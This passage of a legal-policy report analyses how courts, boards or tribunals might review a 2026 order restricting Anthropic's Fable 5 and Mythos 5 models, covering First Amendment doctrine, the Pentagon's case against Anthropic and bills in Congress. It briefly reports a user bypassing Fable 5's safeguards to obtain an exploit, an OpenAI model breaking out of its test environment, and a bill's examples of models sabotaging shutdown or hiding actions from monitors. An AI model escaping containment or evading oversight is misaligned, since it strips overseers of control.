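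Technical members with clearances could challenge some of the secret evidence that would otherwise go untested. Felten, one of the fired privacy-board members, is a computer scientist. Experts like him on an AI tribunal could rerun a jailbreak in a secure room, try it on rival models, and ask for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. They shouldn't replace the developer's own experts, who know the model better and have a reason to look for mistakes in the evidence.

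Delayed publication lets the public check the tribunal's reasoning later. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and the tribunal could set a similar deadline for releasing its reasons. Officials would have to persuade the tribunal to extend it. An attack method that still works on other models might justify a long extension. The tribunal could still publish the legal standard and the result immediately, because developers need to know the rule to comply with it and the tribunal can state the rule without revealing the method.

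### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Independence | Technical competence | Transparency | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | Life-tenured judges, whom the Chief Justice assigns for seven years | Generalist judges, with outside advisers in some cases | Closed hearings, yearly figures, and redacted rulings, often several months later | A special appeals court, then the Supreme Court |
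| Investment committee | The President can dismiss every voting member and makes the final decision | Intelligence assessment and experts from several departments | Confidential filings, yearly totals, and public presidential orders | No review of the President's findings, but courts can check procedure |
| Export controls | The Secretary serves at the President's pleasure | Department staff, and other agencies on licence applications | Private letters to companies | Mainly constitutional claims and clear breaches of the statute |
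| Privacy board | Fixed terms, but no written removal protection | Members with clearances, sometimes including technologists | Public reports with separate classified versions | Little to review, because the board only advises |

The surveillance court is the best evidence that a body can work in secret without depending on the President. Its main weakness is that it can't invite the target of a wiretap to object, because a spy who learned of the wiretap would stop talking. But an AI developer already knows that officials have restricted its model, so the tribunal has no reason to hear only one side.

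The investment committee works with intelligence about foreign governments, yet it has deadlines, and the companies it reviews have a right to the unclassified evidence. So secrecy doesn't explain why export-control letters come with neither deadlines nor a right to evidence. Congress could add both to export-control law without creating a tribunal. But the committee's careful process doesn't make the President's final decision independent, so companies that distrust him have little reason to trust the outcome.

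The privacy board shows how membership can become a problem. People who can't read the evidence have to rely on those who can, and they trust a finding more when members with different loyalties agree on it. A tribunal hearing secret evidence should therefore uphold a restriction only if members from both parties take part. If vacancies make that impossible, the case should go to a life-tenured judge, who can see the same evidence.

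## How closely would courts review a decision to restrict a model?

Whichever body restricts a model, the losing side will probably challenge the decision in federal court. Judges decide for themselves what the law means, accept findings of fact that have reasonable support, and defer most to predictions, especially about national security. They review orders that restrict speech much more closely. If they come to treat frontier models as speech, the First Amendment could limit Congress's choice of tribunal as much as *Slaughter* does.

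### Law, facts and predictions

For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to use "independent judgment". Congress can still leave a choice to officials, often by using a word such as "reasonable". Judges then check only that the officials stayed within their limits and reasoned sensibly. So judges would review a decision more closely if Congress banned models that give attackers "substantial help" than if it banned models that the Secretary reasonably finds to give such help.

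Whether a prompt typed abroad involves an "export" is a legal question of this kind. But in June, Anthropic would have struggled to win on this point because export-control law is exempt from ordinary review.

Courts still defer to officials' interpretations of their own rules, as the Supreme Court did to the Labor Secretary's in *Martin*. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept this deference, but only when the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the interpretation is reasonable and draws on the agency's expertise. The justices may one day end this deference too. Until then, a Secretary who sets the danger threshold by rule will have an easier time defending an interpretation of it than one who relies on the statute's wording.

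After a formal hearing, judges uphold an agency's finding of fact if a reasonable person could have reached it from the evidence, even if they would have found otherwise. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the Supreme Court told courts to count the report of the examiner who heard the witnesses as part of that evidence. A board that rejects its examiner's finding therefore has a weaker case on appeal. This is another reason to give an AI board well-protected examiners.

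Besides the factual question of whether Fable 5 wrote a working exploit, a court would have to review a prediction about whether criminals would do serious damage with it. The leading case on predictions is *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, reasoning that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But the commission had been open about the uncertainty and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere to offset this one, so a court wouldn't defer as much to an order without reasons, like Lutnick's.

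The justices took a similar approach in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about a planned railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had rejected the environmental study for neglecting the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told judges to accept an agency's choices about what to study if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The law in that case only requires agencies to study a project's effects, so the decision is weaker support for deference when officials take a product off the market.

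Even under the deferential test, officials have to explain their decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court sent the decision back, partly because the regulators hadn't explained why they didn't simply require airbags. If this test applied to AI restrictions, Commerce would have to explain why a narrower order wouldn't work.

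### Predictions about security

Judges are even more reluctant when officials cite national security. In the *Egan* case, a labourer at a naval submarine facility lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance. The Supreme Court reasoned that an "outside nonexpert body" can't sensibly review a prediction about who might betray secrets.

That reasoning favors the tribunal in two ways. A panel of scientists with clearances isn't a nonexpert body, at least on what a model can do. Justice Blackmun also wrote that courts hold back in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so an AI statute could tell the tribunal, and the judges who review it, to weigh the security evidence for themselves. Officials would still have the better claim to deference on matters such as what a foreign government intends.

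### Is a model speech?

Under the First Amendment, officials who restrict speech because of its content face strict scrutiny. They must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and they usually fail. If they burden speech while aiming at something other than its content, they face intermediate scrutiny and must show that the restriction serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A restriction that doesn't affect speech needs only a rational basis under the Constitution.

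The Supreme Court has never decided whether a model's weights or answers are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the question for approval regulation, under which a developer would need a licence before training or releasing a model. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody discusses one by one.

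Mark and Scher's main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without an export licence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the version of a program that people read, can be speech. The judges expressly left open whether the same is true of object code, the version a computer runs. Mark and Scher nevertheless interpret the decision as denying protection to object code, and they compare model weights to it. The court also withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its encryption rules, so the decision is not binding.

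One argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them so that others can study and build on them, and a ban on publication stops that exchange. Mark and Scher acknowledge another argument against their own view, which is that a language model's function is to produce expression, so judges may find it harder to separate function from expression than they would with the structural plans of a skyscraper.

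Even so, judges can accept that weights are partly expressive and still let officials regulate what the weights do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted the program's function. A similar ruling is probably the most likely result for weights.

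A model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Someone who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still speaking, and the First Amendment also protects people who want to read the pamphlet. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a law that made Americans send in a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar whom Mark and Scher cite, argues that the same reasoning covers what people read from an AI. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Mark and Scher favor protection when a person uses the model as a tool, but doubt that courts will give a model speech rights of its own.

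The few rulings on AI output come from trial judges. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway in Florida ruled in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling. The free-speech argument was stronger when a person had plainly used AI to say something. In October 2024 a judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive election material, in a suit by a man who had used an AI-generated voice to parody Kamala Harris.

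Developers might also claim protection for their own choices about how a model answers, as newspapers do for editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression. But Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether that would still be true if a company left the choices to an AI.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests the government could win even if a court finds that a restriction affects speech. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law against the app's Chinese owner had to satisfy the First Amendment. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the law's purpose, to stop China collecting data on 170 million American users, didn't depend on what those users said. They didn't require complete evidence that the law would achieve this. But they stressed that the ruling was narrow, and Justice Gorsuch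 had serious doubts that the law was neutral about content.

An order based on a model's ability to break into computers might get the same treatment, but Mark and Scher warn that rules against particular answers, such as instructions for a biological weapon, may count as restrictions on content. They think such rules could survive even strict scrutiny, relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court there let the government ban training designated terrorist groups, even in settling disputes peacefully, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Their argument is convincing for a specified weapon or attack, but they acknowledge that judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. An order aimed at a model's political answers would very probably fail.

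### Prior restraint

Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone can hear it. In 1971 the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart thought only "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" would have justified an injunction. Mark and Scher found a rare exception in 1979, when a district judge blocked a magazine article that claimed to explain the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after another newspaper printed similar information, and it would have the same difficulty if someone had already copied a model's weights.

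Licensing systems get more room if they have the right safeguards. The main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction because the system didn't meet these conditions:

- The censor must either allow the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
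- The censor, not the exhibitor, must bring the case and prove it.
- A judge must give a prompt final decision.

Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor's business is to censor, so a censor may care less about free expression than a judge does.

In *Bernstein* the Ninth Circuit applied these conditions to export licences for encryption software and found that the licensing system did not meet them. Disputes that reached the President had no deadline, and applicants couldn't ask a court to review a refusal. Export controls still have much the same weaknesses. A court that treated Fable 5 as speech could have reached the same conclusion about the June order.

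The justices have relaxed the conditions in some settings. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three of them thought a city that licensed sex shops needn't go to court itself, because a business with money at stake will sue if it has to. A frontier developer also has a great deal of money at stake. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that *Freedman* doesn't apply to permit systems that ignore content, provided that they have clear standards and courts can review them. Customs officers who seize supposedly obscene photographs must meet stricter limits. In 1971 the justices gave them 14 days to start a court case and the courts 60 days to finish it.

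Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong First Amendment protection instead of hoping that courts will give AI less. On that assumption, the possible tribunals differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | Who has to file | Who has to prove the case | When a judge rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's June letter | The developer | The developer | No deadline |
| Approval court | The developer | The developer, unless Congress says otherwise | Before release, with no deadline unless Congress sets one |
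| Review court for challenges to the Secretary's orders | The developer | Whichever side Congress chooses | After the order takes effect |
| Board whose members the President can fire | The developer | Whichever side Congress chooses at the board, the developer on appeal | After the board has ruled |
| Court-order design | The government | The government | Before the order, apart from a short emergency order |

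The court-order design meets every *Freedman* condition with almost no changes. A review court could come close if Congress required the Secretary to file each restriction with the judges within a few days and prove the danger, and if the restriction lapsed when the judges didn't rule by a fixed date. The approval court is in the weakest position of the proposed bodies, because a developer would have to stay silent until it proved its right to speak.

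No court has decided whether judges without life tenure can supply the judicial decision that *Freedman* requires. Justice Brennan's recommended model was a New York procedure in which state judges, who serve limited terms, had to rule within two days after trial, so life tenure is probably not essential. But tribunal members whom the President can fire would struggle to show that they are independent of the censor.

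### Notice, hearings and emergencies

The Fifth Amendment protects developers even if models aren't speech. The government may not take away property or liberty without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor obstacle to licensing, but they want Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A company that already has a model on sale, as Anthropic did in June, has a better claim than one still asking for permission.

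Officials don't always have to hear from a company before acting against it. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court let them seize shipments of a food supplement with allegedly misleading labels because the company could contest the seizures in court afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately. The law specified what kind of danger justified closure and required a decision within five days when a mine operator requested temporary relief.

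Commerce could therefore probably take a model off the market before hearing from its developer, if Congress defined what counts as an emergency and guaranteed the developer a hearing within days, ideally before the tribunal.

Companies are also entitled to fair notice of a rule before they are punished for breaking it. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against two television networks because the regulator had tightened its policy on swearing and nudity after the broadcasts. The Cato Institute found last summer that there was no published standard for restricting a model, and an official who punished a developer without one would face the same objection. A temporary order that only stops future harm would be easier to defend than a fine.

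### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the fullest test so far of how judges review a security judgment about an AI company. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits on military use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans too. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them.

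Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was a lack of "trust", which it attributed partly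 to Anthropic's criticism in the press.

Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on security, but she compared their reasons with their conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence days before he called it a threat. His department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards, and the government was still discussing work on Mythos. She ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation for speech, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that Hegseth had violated the statute and acted arbitrarily. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But he agreed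 that officials can't end judicial review just by citing national security.

The appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reached nearly the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic, quotes the majority's call for "more deference" on national security assessments in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The case depended heavily on the 2018 statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" meant hostile acts such as sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that motive was irrelevant, so an open refusal to allow certain uses could qualify.

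On notice and free speech, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority made two further rulings:

- **Notice.** Any failure to warn Anthropic was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider.
- **Free speech.** Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but the Pentagon had acted because the company rejected a contract term, not because of its views.

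The different statutes explain part of the disagreement, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in her statute. They don't explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation and the need for a hearing, since both were looking at the same events. The majority's reasoning on notice is the less convincing part of its decision. When Anthropic later got a chance to respond, it had to persuade the man who had publicly announced the label, and he took more than two months to answer. With an independent tribunal, someone else would have considered Anthropic's response.

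The case is an imperfect guide to deployment restrictions, because the Pentagon was also a customer choosing its own software. That influenced the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend the label during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judges managing military purchases during a conflict. An order that stops the public from using a model has much wider effects, so judges may examine it more closely. They may not do so quickly, since the appeals court took 200 days even after speeding up the case.

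For a developer, the wording of the power probably matters more than the judges' independence. All of these judges had life tenure, yet two of them accepted the Pentagon's view because the statute was broadly worded. The written record matters too, since Lin could test the official reasons only because the government had to produce that record.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company complained in its petition that an American company got "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", which earlier decisions had given notice. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings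 in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

A rehearing might not settle the constitutional questions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented only on the meaning of the statute. She thought it covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. If the full court agrees with her, it could rule for Anthropic without deciding whether a hearing after the order is enough.

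## What would the proposals in Congress have done with the June 2026 order?

In 2026 members of Congress proposed at least half a dozen plans for dealing with dangerous frontier models. Most would have left the decision about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with the Commerce Secretary or another official whom the President can dismiss. They differ mainly in what that official must find, how much he must explain, and how long he can wait before a judge reviews the order.

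### Who would decide

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came closest to proposing a tribunal with their 2023 outline for an "independent oversight body" that would license developers of advanced models. After *Slaughter*, the President could almost certainly fire the heads of such a body, because licensing private companies is executive work. Their current bill would instead have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate risks such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley said the administration already did some of this informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September.

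A July bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the Commerce Department's standards institute. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's main requirement is that developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available. The fine penalises withholding access but does not ban a model that fails a test. Warner's September version would have created an AI Safety Board and required access 45 days before release, but it failed to advance on 29 September.

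The plan with the most powerful backers came from Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They never published a text. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. A later Reuters report, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), adds that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

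Reuters leaves unclear whether the government would need a judge's approval before blocking a release. It reports that negotiators were considering "involving federal courts" if the government wanted to block one, but also that companies could challenge the decision there. Requiring approval first would make the plan resemble the court-order design, while letting officials block a model on their own would force the developer to sue while its product was off the market. Cruz's call for "independent judges" fits either version.

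Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed giving the Homeland Security Secretary the power to slow or shut down AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is narrower, requiring the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred" outside structured testing. Examples include a model that sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, pursues a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

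Nothing known about the June incident fits that list. A user got Fable 5 to do something Anthropic had tried to prevent, which is a failure of safeguards but not a loss of control. The bill better fits a different incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment a week before the bill was introduced. OpenAI could argue that this happened during testing, but the bill defines red-teaming to cover only tests in "a controlled environment".

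Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the two broadest House proposals. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would make developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake". Their July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a detailed procedure for stopping a model. The Commerce Secretary would decide, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints and who can't veto an order. Trahan defended putting the work in Commerce, saying it would be "out in the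 open where the public can see it".

Other members of Congress wanted stricter measures. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna proposed certifying new models and creating a federal agency, while Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that a separate Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules. Since June, the President has been able to dismiss the commissioners who would enforce those rules.

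### After the November elections

The talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. No agreed text seems to have appeared since.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will have to be reintroduced, and Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that let them schedule votes. Maria Cantwell, now the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also mentions her own plan for "catastrophic" AI risks.

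The President could still veto a bill passed by a new majority. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, and Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Democrats might also hesitate to strengthen his Commerce Secretary's blocking power. That could make them more inclined to have judges decide, although no Democratic leader seems to have said so.

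### The standard the June order would have had to meet

Deciding bodies should be compared under the same standard, and the FRONTIER Act has the most precise one available. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Illinois Act uses the same thresholds. The model must also do one of several things, such as help with a cyber weapon in a way that "is not publicly available", or carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

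The public evidence about Fable 5 falls well short of this. The government could have argued more persuasively that a bypass that worked on small tasks might also unlock the much greater hacking ability of Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Testers could have checked that directly by using the bypass on harder targets.

The bill leaves open whether Anthropic could rely on its main defence, that weaker public models could do the same thing. Help that anyone can get from Claude Haiku 4.5 sounds "publicly available", but the bill, like the Illinois Act, has a separate exclusion that covers only information from a source "other than a foundation model". The government would argue that Congress wrote this exclusion so that a developer couldn't defend one risky model by pointing to another. Anthropic would answer that the exclusion concerns information, whereas the "publicly available"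 clause concerns assistance with a weapon. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide the question without deferring to an agency's reading.

On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost a hearing about Fable 5. It might have had classified evidence that would have changed the outcome, and the four routes below differ in how soon anyone outside the department could have learned whether it did.

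### An executive block with a court challenge

The FRONTIER Act sets out every step of this route. The only assumption is that Anthropic files its requests on Monday 15 June, the first working day after Lutnick's letter.

- On 12 June Lutnick serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. He must describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state what would get the order lifted, and tell Anthropic how to fix the problem if it can be fixed. If he thinks there is no time to warn the company first, he must explain why in writing.
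- By 15 June he sends the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees. Anthropic asks for an expedited hearing and, separately, for the order's withdrawal.
- By 29 June he must answer the request for withdrawal.
- By 15 July he, or a hearing officer he picks, must hold the hearing, and he must issue a decision.
- By 22 July the provisional order lapses unless he has replaced it with a final order, which needs a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it any number of times on new findings.

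At the hearing, Lutnick would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give Anthropic everything he relied on. The hearing clause makes no exception for classified material, though the publication clause does. Officials would surely resist handing over intelligence reports, so Congress would need to say what happens if they refuse. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

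Under the bill, no court could have reviewed the provisional order until Lutnick issued a final one, except on some constitutional claims. If he had taken all the time allowed, the case would not have reached a judge until after 15 July, at least 33 days after the order and two weeks after Fable 5 actually returned to the market. Had Anthropic not asked for a hearing, the provisional order could have run for 45 days, until 27 July. If Lutnick had then let it lapse without a final order, no judge would have ruled on whether the facts justified it. The June order was short enough to have ended without that ruling. The restriction on court review would also have applied to Legion LegalTech's lawsuit, filed on 23 June.

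The exception for constitutional claims may not help much. It covers a claim that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. Anthropic won in California on a claim about an official's motive, by proving that Hegseth had punished it for its speech. Courts dislike reading statutes to bar constitutional claims, so a judge might still hear such a claim, but the wording is open to dispute.

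After a final order, Anthropic could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. Anthropic would have to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, and the losing side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

The bill would have let Lutnick keep the provisional order unpublished but required him to publish a written basis for each withdrawal. People could have read why Commerce let Mythos 5 return on 26 June and Fable 5 on 30 June, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

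Lutnick's actual letter would have fared worse than an emergency order. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, confirms this intention. A developer could sue immediately over a restriction imposed any other way, so a Secretary who used an export letter for this purpose would face a judge weeks sooner than one who followed the bill. But the ban applies only if catastrophic risk is the official's reason. If Lutnick had cited foreign military intelligence and never mentioned catastrophe, Anthropic would first have had to prove that catastrophe was a substantial part of his real reason.

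### A board in the Commerce Department

Warner's bills would have given officials only early access to the model. For a 9 June release, Anthropic would have had to hand it over by 25 April under the September version, which requires 45 days, or by 19 May under the July version, which requires 21. Six weeks of testing might have done more good than any hearing, because officials could have raised the bypass before customers depended on the product. They might also have missed it, as Anthropic's own testers did. Under the September version, Anthropic would also have had to finish the model by late April or delay the release, since later changes could have made the test results out of date.

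Everything after that is an assumption. Suppose Congress let the Secretary impose an emergency restriction and gave the board the strongest procedures available: a closed record, four votes out of five to uphold it, and automatic expiry if the board doesn't rule in time.

After restricting the models on 12 June, Lutnick would have sent his reasons and evidence to the board on 15 June. Anthropic would have received the Amazon report and CAISI's evaluation, and its cleared lawyers and engineers would have seen any classified material. By 22 June the board would have decided whether the emergency was real enough to keep the models off the market during the case. If fewer than four members agreed that it was, the restriction would have ended then, eight days before Commerce actually lifted it. If four or more agreed, the board's staff would have tried the bypass on Fable 5 and on weaker models,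 and the board would have issued a reasoned decision by 15 July. The Secretary would have had the burden of proof throughout.

Anthropic could appeal to a federal appeals court. Congress could let the Secretary appeal too, as the Labor Secretary can when the workplace safety commission rules against the department.

### A petition to life-tenured judges

Cruz's remark and one reading of the Reuters reports point towards this route, but no bill sets out the steps, so those below are assumptions based on the court-order design. Anthropic notifies the government on 10 May, 30 days before release. Officials find no reason to object, and the models go on sale on 9 June. The statute must therefore also let the government act against a model already in use, or it could not respond to a danger that testers missed during the waiting period.

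On Friday 12 June, the Justice Department would have asked a federal judge for a temporary order, supported by sworn statements from the people who tested the bypass. The judge could have granted one that day for up to 14 days, and extended it once for good cause. The department would have had to convince someone outside the administration before Anthropic switched anything off, though the judge might have heard only the government's side that first day.

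The judge then has until 26 June to hold a hearing. A court-appointed expert, already under contract, spends the first week testing the bypass on Fable 5, Haiku 4.5 and harder targets. Anthropic's lawyers question CAISI's staff under oath. The judge also asks why a narrower order wouldn't work. That question would have been awkward in June, when Commerce allowed Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to return four days before Fable 5. The government would probably answer that Mythos 5 went only to organisations on an approved list. This might support keeping Fable 5 from some users, but it wouldn't explain removing it from all users.

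The judge publishes an opinion with the details of the bypass removed. Either side can appeal, and the order stays in force meanwhile unless Anthropic is likely to win. An appeal as fast as the one in the 1959 steel strike would end in mid-July.

### A non-Article III court

No member of Congress seems to have proposed a specialised AI court with fixed-term judges, so every step of this route is also an assumption. The best version of the court would review the Secretary's orders but not approve releases. After restricting the models on 12 June, Lutnick would have to file his order and evidence with the court by 15 June, so Anthropic wouldn't have to start the case. The court would assign three judges by lot, and two technical examiners would test the bypass. The Secretary would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk.

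The timetable can match the board's, with an emergency ruling by 22 June and a full decision by 15 July. The court publishes the result and the legal standard immediately. It publishes the technical reasons within 90 days, by 13 October, unless the Secretary shows that the bypass still works on other models. Either side can appeal to a federal appeals court.

Anthropic could object that a court without life-tenured judges had no power over the order's effect on American users, because a domestic ban is harder to treat as a matter of public rights than an export control. Congress would have to require the judges to decide that objection together with the merits, to keep it from delaying the emergency ruling.

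### The four routes compared

In this table, plain type marks terms from the FRONTIER Act and italics mark assumptions.

| | Executive block | Commerce board | Life-tenured judges | Non-Article III court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Anthropic asks the Secretary for a hearing, then sues after a final order | *The Secretary, within three days* | *The Justice Department, before any order* | *The Secretary, within three days* |
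| Evidence Anthropic sees | Everything the Secretary relied on | *All unclassified evidence, and the rest through cleared staff* | *Sworn statements and the expert's tests* | *All unclassified evidence, and the rest through cleared staff* |
| Who bears the burden | The Secretary at the hearing, *Anthropic in court* | *The Secretary* | *The government* | *The Secretary* |
| First ruling from outside the Secretary's office | After 15 July, if he uses all his time | *22 June* | *12 June, then 26 June after a hearing* | *22 June* |
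| What the public can read | Final orders, renewals and withdrawals | *Votes and reasons* | *The opinion, without the bypass* | *The result at once, technical reasons by 13 October* |
| Who can appeal | *Either side*, to the D.C. Circuit | *Either side* | *Either side* | *Either side* |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Secretary could lawfully keep a model off the market for weeks without convincing anyone outside the department. Congress could fix most of this with one amendment that let developers go to court as soon as they receive a provisional order. The Kill Switch Act already comes closer to this. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, would get an answer or an automatic refusal within five days, and could then go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a second order.

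### What a President who disliked the result could do

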